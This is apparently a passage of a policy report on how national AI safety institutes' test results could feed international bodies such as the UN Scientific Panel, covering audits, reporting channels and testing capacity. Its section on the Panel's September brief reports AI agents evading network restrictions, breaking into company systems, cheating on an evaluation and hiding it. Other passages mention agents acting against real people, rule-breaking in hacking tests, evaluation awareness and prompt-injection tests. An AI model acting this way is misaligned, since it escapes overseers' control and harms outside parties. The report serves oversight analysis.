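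Results are even harder to trust when readers doubt the institute's independence. The Associated Press reported that some critics worry the American centre's informal reporting line to the White House could let officials alter or mute its findings. Under the June order, the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors. That would probably make the results more reliable, but researchers who work for the Pentagon are unlikely to reassure a government that distrusts the United States.

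Institutes can make a summary easier to check without publishing everything. Besides the pass or fail on each numbered question, they could publish a digital fingerprint of the full records on the day of the test. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. If an institute later showed the records to an inspector, the inspector could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had edited them since, but not that the test was a good one.

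An outside auditor could also read a sample of the records. If a proportion q of the records contain a scoring error, the chance that a random sample of m records contains none is

(1 − q)^m

If an institute scored 5% of its records wrongly, the chance that 60 randomly chosen records would contain no errors is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An auditor who reads 60 records and finds no errors can therefore be fairly confident that the institute scored fewer than 5% wrongly. The auditor has to choose the sample, since the institute could otherwise pick its cleanest records.

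None of these methods deals with evaluation awareness, which Rost separates from ordinary trade secrecy. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a simple statistical tool that outsiders could judge if its owner disclosed how it works. The same disclosure would not be enough to judge a frontier model.

### Different amounts for different readers

An institute does not have to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody. American regulators of medical devices review a company's evidence before a device goes on sale and publish a summary of their decision, an arrangement that Rost rates as strong on accountability. Five Democratic senators asked for a similar split in August 2026, when they requested an unclassified account of how the White House limits access to advanced models, "with a classified annex if necessary" (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats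 Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* has the details). For AI evaluations, there could be three groups of readers:

| Readers | What they could receive | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including the UN Panel | Model version, date, method, score, margin of error, and pass or fail by question number | Some named reports, with less detail than this |
| Other institutes | Private questions, transcripts, working jailbreaks, and results for unreleased models | Some sharing between pairs of institutes |
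| Cleared international staff | A random sample of records, and enough of a secret test to confirm a finding | No arrangement for AI |

Institutes already share some results with one another. In 2024 the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the result to its American counterpart, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed to share information on AI capabilities, risks and good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

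Sharing between institutes could help the UN even if the Panel never saw the confidential material. Two institutes could exchange private questions, test the same model separately and publish a joint statement that their results agreed. Readers would then be relying on two governments instead of one. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 comes close to this, but the two countries are allies, and some states would give more weight to a check by Kenya or Singapore. Each additional institute makes a leak more likely, and a developer may have agreed to let only one institute see its results.

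Security-cleared international staff would be much harder to arrange. They could inspect the records and report that they had confirmed a finding without revealing how. Readers would still have to trust the staff, but they would not work for the government that ran the test. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already handles confidential data from states.

The Panel is not set up to inspect secret results, and its members could not cite them in a way that other scientists could check. A separate secure office could inspect them, but spies would target its files. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about collecting sensitive model details in US government systems.

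Governments would also have to give foreigners access to the models. In 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, MeriTalk reported. An international team could not have inspected those models while the ban applied. Open-weight models would be easier to begin with, because every government can already download them. For these models, the institutes would have to protect only their questions, the test records and any secret knowledge behind the tests, and the international staff could rerun part of the test.

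## Reporting channels that already cross borders

An institute that is free to publish a result still needs someone abroad to receive and use it. Several channels already carry information about AI across borders, but most carry companies' accounts of how they manage risk or reports of incidents. The International AI Safety Report comes closest to linking national tests with international readers.

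### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The 30 nations at the Bletchley summit agreed to develop an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home. They had not chosen one by February 2026, when the second edition came out. Nine of the 14 people in that edition's secretariat worked at UK AISI, and the other five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

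The writing team has more than 30 members, mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks. A panel of advisers gives technical feedback on their drafts, and the writers decide what to print. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic and social policy) each nominated one adviser, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio made the final decision in disputes, and advisers could record their disagreement in a footnote or an appendix.

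All of the Network's ten members except the United States have an adviser. In July 2025 the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report* panel still listed a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, which houses NIST and CAISI, but the report's 2026 edition lists no American adviser. China has an adviser, although it does not belong to the Network.

The UN's adviser in July 2025 was Amandeep Gill, its under-secretary-general for digital and emerging technologies. The rules entitle advisers to a near-final draft, so a senior UN official could see the evidence before publication. But Gill represented the UN as an organisation, not the Panel, which did not yet exist.

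### How the 2026 edition uses institutes' tests

Institutes do not have to send the writers anything, and there is no standard form for submitting results. The writers read what institutes publish, as they do academic papers. The 2024 rules allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, so a test report on an institute's website can qualify.

The 2026 edition's discussion of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to new hardware and keep running, includes a chart of UK AISI's scores for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both models did well on tasks that involved obtaining computing power, but their results on other tasks varied more. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Elsewhere they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among leading models, so the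 chart covers models that developers had already replaced.

The paper cites other institute work for its methods, including NIST's tests of whether planted instructions can hijack AI agents and a UK AISI toolkit for running agents in an isolated environment. It presents both as attempts to fill gaps in the evidence about how reliable agents are, and gives no scores from either.

The writers rely on developers for evidence about some of the most dangerous abilities. Their chart of how models perform on tasks related to biological and chemical weapons uses figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published about their own models. An institute's results would let readers check those figures, but these are the results institutes have most reason to withhold.

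The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers evidence published before December 2025. UK AISI, which hosts the report's secretariat, released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of evaluations, on 18 December. This was a few weeks after the cut-off, so the next yearly edition would include it when it was about a year old.

Bengio and his two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, accept in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report is too slow, so in 2025 they began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The second update, in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. A Key Update is probably the quickest way for a new test result to reach an international report.

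The 2026 edition also narrows its scope to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement the Panel's work. It drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Tests of hacking skills fit this scope well, but the Network's results on privacy and intellectual property in ten languages have no obvious place in it.

Outside organisations can produce evidence specifically for the report. For the 2026 edition, the OECD developed four scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute worked on forecasts. An institute could similarly run an agreed set of tasks on the leading models shortly before each deadline. Part of the report would then rest on regular measurement, which is closer to surveillance than to synthesis.

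### Companies' reports under the G7 Hiroshima Process

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large advanced economies produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In 2024, G7 members asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

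In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire built around the 11 actions in the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists risk management, risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing among its subjects. Organisations complete the questionnaire themselves and can submit it at any time. The OECD publishes the answers on its website and invites organisations to update them every year.

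Twenty-five organisations reported in the first round. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The OECD analysed their answers in September 2025. The number was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group.

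Later that month, the OECD introduced a simpler version with different questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on them, and organisations that only use them. More than 50 organisations had promised to complete it by 29 May, according to the OECD (2026), including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The list did not include Anthropic or Google, which had both reported in the first round, or DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose models CAISI has assessed. These five companies could still have submitted reports by 1 September, the cut-off for the OECD's next review.

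The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page calls the framework's first version a "monitoring mechanism". As in surveillance, organisations answer the same questions at intervals. But the answers describe companies' procedures, so a developer can explain how it tests for hacking skills without giving any model's score. Bengio and colleagues found substantial variation across the published reports, so readers may struggle to compare even the procedures.

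This system has no dedicated place for government test results. A developer could mention that UK AISI had tested its model, but it would choose which findings to describe. An institute could not sensibly file a report on someone else's model, because the questions concern how an organisation manages its own AI.

### Incidents

Incident reports record harm that AI has caused in use, so they can help monitoring bodies find problems that tests miss. Since 2023, the OECD has run a public monitor that finds AI incidents in news articles. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. In February 2025, it also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. Governments can choose whether to use the framework.

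The monitor is independent of companies because it doesn't need their cooperation, but it depends on what journalists notice. A chatbot that gives a customer absurd advice is likely to make the news, while an attempted model theft that a company quietly stops may never be recorded. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press interest.

A test result could enter the monitor only indirectly, such as through a news story. A story about the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 might count as a hazard, because a model that can break into a small company's network could plausibly cause harm. But a news story is unlikely to include the details a scientist would need to reuse the result.

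### Reports to the EU AI Office

The EU's reporting rules cross borders because they apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. Under the AI Act, developers whose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines for the first report:

| What the model was involved in | Days to report after the developer learns of its involvement |
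|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list given by Bengio and colleagues includes neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

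The code might also bring government test results to the AI Office. When signatories release a covered model, they send the office a report on its risks and safeguards, along with any available reports from independent outside evaluators who took part in the testing. If an institute tested the model and gave the developer a written report, that report might be included.

This route depends on the developer having a report to attach, and it ends at the AI Office in Brussels. The Act's confidentiality rules restrict what the AI Office can pass on, and the code requires developers to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. The International AI Safety Report is another channel, and in July 2025 the EU's nominee to it was Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the AI Office. He could tell the report's writers which public evidence seemed weak, but not what a developer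 had reported in confidence.

### American state laws

Three American states have passed laws with similar duties to report to state authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

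If a developer lost control of a model and someone died, the developer might have to report the incident to New York within three days, the EU AI Office within 10 and California within 15. Each authority would receive a separate report, and the state laws create no route for sending those reports abroad. Foreign readers can use the safety frameworks that developers publish, but these contain plans, not measurements of what a model can do.

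These European and American duties fall on developers, so they don't cover harm during a government's own tests. When AI agents under test at UK AISI acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, the institute published an account. No international rule required this, and another institute could have kept a similar incident secret.

### Where a government test result can go

The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how few of these channels were designed for government tests. The model's developer, Moonshot AI, had not promised to complete the OECD's questionnaire. The finding was not an incident, so no reporting deadline applied. The AI Office would receive the assessment under the EU code only if Moonshot AI followed the code and attached the assessment. The International AI Safety Report could cite the assessment in its next edition, but its writers would have to find it and judge its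 quality themselves.

Had Kimi K3 instead contributed to a death in Europe, and had the EU classed it as a model with systemic risk, Moonshot AI would have had a legal duty to inform the AI Office. Companies' disclosures and incidents have forms and addressees that government test results lack:

| Information | Form | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| How companies manage risk | OECD questionnaire | The OECD, which publishes it | At any time, with yearly updates invited |
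| Serious incidents | Set by each law or code; OECD criteria are optional | EU AI Office or state authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the event and the law |
| Developers' own assessments of their most capable models | Model report under the EU code | EU AI Office | At release |
| Government test results | No common international form | Nobody in particular | When the institute chooses to publish |

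Part of the reason is legal. A regulator can order a company to report, but governments must agree before one is obliged to share test results with another. The institutes also developed to advise their own ministers and help developers fix weaknesses, neither of which requires a standard reporting form.

Agreeing on what a record should contain would be the easier half of the problem, because the Network and the Canadian institute have already listed much of what evaluators should disclose. Someone would also have to collect the records in one place and ask about missing ones. A company that ignores its duties to the EU risks a fine, but no international body was responsible for asking why the American centre cut back its published assessments in 2026.

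## What the UN bodies may ask for and what they have used

The Panel is the obvious candidate to collect governments' test results, because it already reports on AI to every UN member. General Assembly resolution 79/325 sets out what the Panel may do. Its preliminary report of July 2026 and its September brief on a security incident show what evidence it relies on.

### What resolution 79/325 allows

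The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel summarizes existing research each year and can also issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. Neither the summary nor the briefs may prescribe policy. For example, the Panel could explain what happened in countries that require testing before release, but it could not tell other governments to require it.

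The Panel can ask testers, developers and governments for information, but they may refuse. It lacks the power of the EU's AI Office to order a company to give it access to a model. The UN General Assembly's terms let Panel members consult outside experts informally, so a member could call a tester at UK AISI and ask why two published scores differ. The Panel's Co-Chairs also speak to the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they could use those meetings to tell governments which test results the Panel lacks.

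In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named seven subjects, from labour markets to the environment, on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Institutes directly test only one of them: how far AI helps people outside governments to misuse chemistry and biology. The Panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise such people need, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk. Uplift studies could help to measure it, but institutes have strong reasons to withhold the results.

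Funding also limits the Panel. The Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, as long as these are public. The Assembly set aside nothing for computing power or test engineers, so the Panel could not run its own evaluations.

The mandate therefore fits the three uses of test results very differently:

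| Use | What the Panel can do now | What would need a new decision by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Summarise published results in its yearly report or a brief, and ask experts to explain them | Nothing |
| Surveillance | Summarise a regular series of scores, if institutes publish one | A duty to send in scores, an office to receive them and money to run it |
| Verification | Judge whether published evidence supports a claim | Access to models and test records, and staff whom governments trust to see them |

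Surveillance could begin without a new mandate if the institutes agreed among themselves to test each important new model under one protocol and publish the scores. The scores would then count as existing research, and the Panel could report the trend every year. But the institutes could stop at any time, as CAISI largely did in 2026, and the Panel could only point out the gap.

Verifying a developer's claim would be harder, because the Panel could compare it with published tests but could not enter a company or demand records. The Panel wrote in July that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

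### The military limit

The Assembly restricted the Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain. The Panel therefore left autonomous weapons out of its July report. It also treats malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military.

Tests of frontier models are harder to classify as civilian or military. A high score on a hacking test describes a skill that a criminal gang, a bank's security team and an army could all use. The Panel can probably cite such a score, because its July report discusses AI and cybersecurity at length. It could not go on to discuss what armed forces might do with the same model.

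Governments could also use the limit as a reason to share less. UK AISI tests models with defence science agencies, and in the United States the director of the NSA decides which models are covered frontier models. Either government could argue that some of its tests are military and so outside the Panel's remit. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If he is right, the limit will exclude more of the evidence over time.

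### A mandate that may change in 2027

The Panel members' three-year terms end in early 2029, but governments may decide the Panel's future before then. During its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, the Assembly can consider whether to continue the Panel and the Global Dialogue. In the same session, it will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first decided to create both bodies.

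The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. The meeting's Co-Chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review. Those consultations would be a government's best chance to propose that the Panel receive test results regularly.

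Uncertainty about the Panel's future matters more for tracking AI over time than for summarizing published research. A summary stays useful if the Panel closes, but an institute that redesigned its tests to give the Panel yearly scores could find after two or three years that nobody was collecting them.

### What the Panel found about testing

In July, the Panel called methods for evaluating AI "underdeveloped" and the institutions that should provide independent assessments "embryonic". CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the Panel's main concern was access. It wrote that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. It concluded that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

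This describes the British and American arrangements for closed models well, but it fits open-weight models less well because institutes can test those without permission. It has also been less accurate for the EU since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its power to compel access, a month after the Panel published.

The other problems on the Panel's list are familiar from the institutes' own work: models that have memorised the answers, tests that are too easy, deception, evaluation awareness, and agents that are harder to test than chatbots. The Panel discussed three responses:

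- **Tests in live environments.** The model has to carry out a task, as in a cyber range. These environments cost more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have invested enough to create them.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers look inside a model for signs of hidden behaviour, for instance with a program trained to detect dishonesty. Outsiders can do this for a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than a normal test requires.
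- **Continuous measurement.** Someone tracks how a system behaves after release, using incident reports, users' experiences and anonymised data on how people use it.

Institutes are poorly placed to do the last of these because only developers hold detailed data about use, and they have no common standard for analysing it without invading users' privacy. Even the developer may not know how people use an open-weight model.

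The Panel also insisted on evaluating the deployed system with its tools, environment and users, because testing a model alone reveals too little. One of its examples is a fraud in East Africa that uses mobile payments and a local language. A test of the bare model in English might find that it writes convincing scam messages, but would not show whether an agent built on the model could collect the money, or whether its safeguards recognise the scam in that language.

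Institutes are not yet ready to supply much of this evidence. The Network's members have not settled how to test whole systems, and their July manual covers only tests that a computer can mark. Whole-system results are also harder to compare, because tools, languages and users vary between countries. Two institutes could test the same model in different products and get different scores that are both correct.

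Tests of the bare model are still necessary because they show what someone could get from an open-weight model after removing its safeguards. A government would want that result alongside the one for the public product, and the Panel's wording risks undervaluing bare-model tests.

The Panel mentioned the Network only briefly, under its old name, in a list of places where developers, governments and scientists already talk to one another. The list also included standards bodies, the OECD's partnership on AI, and an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. The Panel called each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and wrote that more sustained processes are needed. This criticism is about dialogue, not the quality of the institutes' tests. It is mostly fair to the Network, which has ten members, deals almost entirely with measurement, and has published no joint exercise since the one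 in July 2025.

The Panel then suggested a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for a continuous dialogue open to all countries, presenting it as a complement to the existing venues. Although it may not prescribe policy, it still came close to recommending a larger role for the UN, which created the Panel.

### What evidence the Panel used in July

The Panel's main text does not name any government institute as the source of a test score. Its opening chart shows the best published results on three benchmarks, with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress:

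| Test | Earlier best score | Best score in the July report |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath, mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

Another chart combines Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks with METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In a box on hacking, the Panel drew on publications by Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It reported, for example, that the newest restricted models could reproduce known flaws in 83.1% of tasks in a public benchmark, up from 22.6% a year earlier. UK AISI has published its own hacking results for one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview. Readers would have learned more from seeing the developer's and the institute's results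 together, because the institute has no commercial interest in how the model performs.

The Panel cited a 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues that measures how far AI agents get through multi-step cyberattacks, as UK AISI's cyber ranges do. It used the paper as an example of the move towards live environments and gave none of its results.

Institutes' findings may have reached the Panel indirectly. It repeatedly cited the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose writers read institutes' publications. But that edition covers evidence from before December 2025, so any findings that reached the Panel this way were at least seven months old when it published them. Two rounds of summary had also removed most of the details a careful reader would need, such as token limits and margins of error.

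Time partly explains these choices. The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July, which left it four months to cover topics from farming to children's rights. Epoch AI and METR also publish series of scores that cover many models over several years. The institutes have no such public series, so anyone charting progress will use the private ones. In effect, the Panel is summarising monitoring done by private organisations.

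The chart uses a test that is nearly saturated, since the best models score about 95% on it. The Panel warned about saturated tests elsewhere in the report. Institutes' harder private tests would be more informative, provided the institutes repeated them on each new model and published the results.

### The September brief

The Panel's first thematic brief concerned an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that the company was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions on their network access. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They also cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

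The Panel released its brief about two months later, on 21 September, and distinguished two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, a mistake that more competent systems make less often. A system may also pursue a goal that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment. Greater competence makes this second failure worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The Panel put the incident in the second group because the agents worked together to cheat on a test and conceal the evidence.

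In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel used "loss of control" to mean cases where people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. The Panel did not predict a severe case or estimate when one might happen, but it concluded that stopping the agents in this incident gives no assurance that humans will be able to stop more capable ones.

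The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research, according to its web summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Neither that summary nor the press release names a government institute among the sources. The wider research may include work by institutes, but none of their tests were important enough to the findings for the Panel to mention them in either document.

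This is unsurprising because the brief reconstructs an event inside two companies. Investigators needed the companies' records, and a score from a national laboratory would not have shown what the agents did. If both companies had stayed silent, the Panel could not have compelled them to disclose anything. The Panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

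Institutes could help measure how often agents behave like this, which a single incident cannot show. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's Co-Chair, said that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. UK AISI's study of cheating supports this, since in its hacking tests every model analysed sometimes broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task. If several institutes counted such behaviour in the same way for each new model, the Panel could report whether it is becoming more common. The Network has not yet written guidance for tests of this kind.

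UK AISI's incident on 28 July would be a useful comparison, because agents being tested there also acted against real people and organisations. The Panel issued the brief as an unedited first version and plans to post updates, so it could still add evidence from institutes.

The brief is also the best available test of the UN's description of the Panel as an early-warning system. Two months is far quicker than a yearly report, and was possible because the Assembly had allowed the Panel to write briefs. But the Panel was analysing a breach that a company had already announced. To warn governments earlier, it would need to learn about dangerous abilities before they cause harm, and that knowledge comes mainly from tests on unreleased models.

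### Calls for institutes and governments to do more

Guterres responded to the brief on the day it came out. He encouraged outside experts, including those at AI companies and AI safety institutes, to engage with the Panel, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports. He did not ask institutes to submit results, and news accounts of the invitation mention no procedure, form or deadline. The resolution already allowed informal consultation, so the invitation gave the Panel no new power. It may still help, since a tester who wants to advise the Panel can show it to a manager.

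Also on 21 September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The President of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the Prime Minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it at UN headquarters as "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) describes what it asks of each group:

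| Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|
| Companies | Mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to trusted evaluation for countries in all regions |
| UN member states | Build on existing mechanisms, and explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification |

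The signatories asked for much more than the Panel's mandate covers. Developers currently choose what British and American testers see, and mandatory testing would remove that choice. The last request also uses the word "verification". But the declaration is a non-binding political statement, and creating a new institution would require a separate decision.

Asianet Newsable names 18 countries that signed the declaration besides Finland and Norway, including four members of the Network (Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore). The President of the European Commission also endorsed it. The list is incomplete, but it does not include the United States, the United Kingdom or China. The American and British institutes run the most advanced tests, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models. Without those three governments, the signatories could agree on common testing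 standards but would struggle to get the models and results to apply them to.

Guterres went further on 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, when he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also said countries need credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation means agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The Network is already working on common methods for evaluation. Guterres can propose that the UN take part, but only governments can decide whether it does.

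### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments had their first chance to discuss the Panel's findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres opened the Global Dialogue with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The Panel presented its preliminary report on the first day and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities.

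The meeting's Co-Chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, then summarised where they saw views converging. The abstract in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists four areas: AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks; deep divides in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit; human rights, above all the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

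The abstract does not mention testing or safety institutes. The last area comes closest, since the Co-Chairs wanted more coherence among existing initiatives, which include the Network. A summary by two Co-Chairs also carries less weight than a text that governments have negotiated, and it contains no instruction that an institute or the Panel could act on.

The Assembly's list of subjects for the Dialogue includes safe and trustworthy AI systems, and ways to make different countries' approaches compatible. Governments could discuss a common record for test results under either heading in 2027. The Dialogue meets for two days a year and has many subjects to cover, so they would need to prepare a proposal in advance.

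### Whether the Panel is independent

Institutes that send evidence to the Panel and governments that read its findings both need to trust that nobody else controls what the Panel publishes. Euronews (2026) reported that Guterres promised in February "rigorous, independent scientific insight" that would let all member states engage on an equal footing.

A sceptic has several reasons for doubt. The Secretary-General drew up the list of the Panel's 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed. His envoy Amandeep Gill and the UN's digital office coordinate the Panel's secretariat. The Panel accepts voluntary contributions, which the Assembly invited from companies as well as governments. The Panel has also suggested a UN platform for dialogue, which would enlarge the role of the UN, the organisation that supports it.

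Guterres addressed the first of these doubts when the Panel first met, saying that its members give assessments independent of any government, company or institution, "including the United Nations" (Guterres, 2026, *AI panel races against time*). In September the Panel added that its secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The Assembly also barred UN employees from membership and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

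These rules protect the Panel well against control by the UN or a single country, but less well against members' private interests. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures or state when a member should withdraw from a discussion. It is stricter about donors, whose contributions must be public.

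The Panel also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads that report and co-chairs the Panel, and another Panel member, Bernhard Schölkopf, is listed as a contributor to the Safety Report's second Key Update, which the UK government published. Shared experts are not a sign of bias, and few people know the field this well. But the Panel cites the Safety Report as evidence, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

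None of the rules can make the Panel independent of its sources. Its September brief had to rely largely on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR's investigation. Regular results from national institutes would reduce this reliance on companies. But a government that distrusts Washington or London would then be relying on a rival state's account instead of a company's, unless institutes in other countries could check it.

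## Which states can test models, and which take part

A government needs people who can run the model again to check another country's test result. The Panel found in July that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). The Network's ten members cover only 35 of the UN's 193 member states, even counting all 27 EU countries.

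### What a state needs to test a model

To test models, an institute needs skilled staff, computing power, access to the models, test sets in the languages spoken in its country, and funding that lasts from one generation of models to the next.

Security specialists are among the hardest staff to find. Before a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, cited a count of 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Although these teams repair hacked systems and do not test AI, an institute needs the same skills to judge whether a model's attack would work.

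Computing power is even more unequal. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and all other countries shared 10%, according to the Panel's July report as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Those clusters mostly matter for building models, however, and testing needs far less. In the Network's hacking exercise of July 2025, each model made ten attempts at 119 tasks with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt:

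119 × 10 × 2.5 million ≈ 3 billion tokens

If a cloud company charged one dollar per million tokens, a full run would cost about $3,000. Testers repeat such runs with other prompts and settings and allow stronger models far more tokens, so a serious evaluation costs many times as much, though most governments could still afford it.

An institute needs a lot of processor memory to run a large model on its own machines. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model in the Network's first exercise, has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Lelapa AI, a South African company, built and tested a small language model with eight A100 processors, which hold at most 640 gigabytes in total. Llama would fit on them only if compressed to one byte per parameter, and compression can change a model's scores. A poorer institute would therefore run fewer tests, and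 its results would be harder to compare with those of a richer one.

Britain and the United States also have most of the known agreements for testing closed models before release. Local test sets need native speakers, and surveillance needs years of funding.

### Taking part in a test and controlling it

Kenya wrote ten tasks on phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, and Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues, who work at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, use this case to separate taking part in an evaluation from having authority over it. Their framework has four dimensions:

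- **Power** covers two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and model access.
- **Access** covers the terms on which an evaluator may use those resources, such as who qualifies, for how long, and whether the evaluator runs the model or only sees its output.
- **Adequacy** asks whether the test is rigorous and whether it suits the place where people will use the system.
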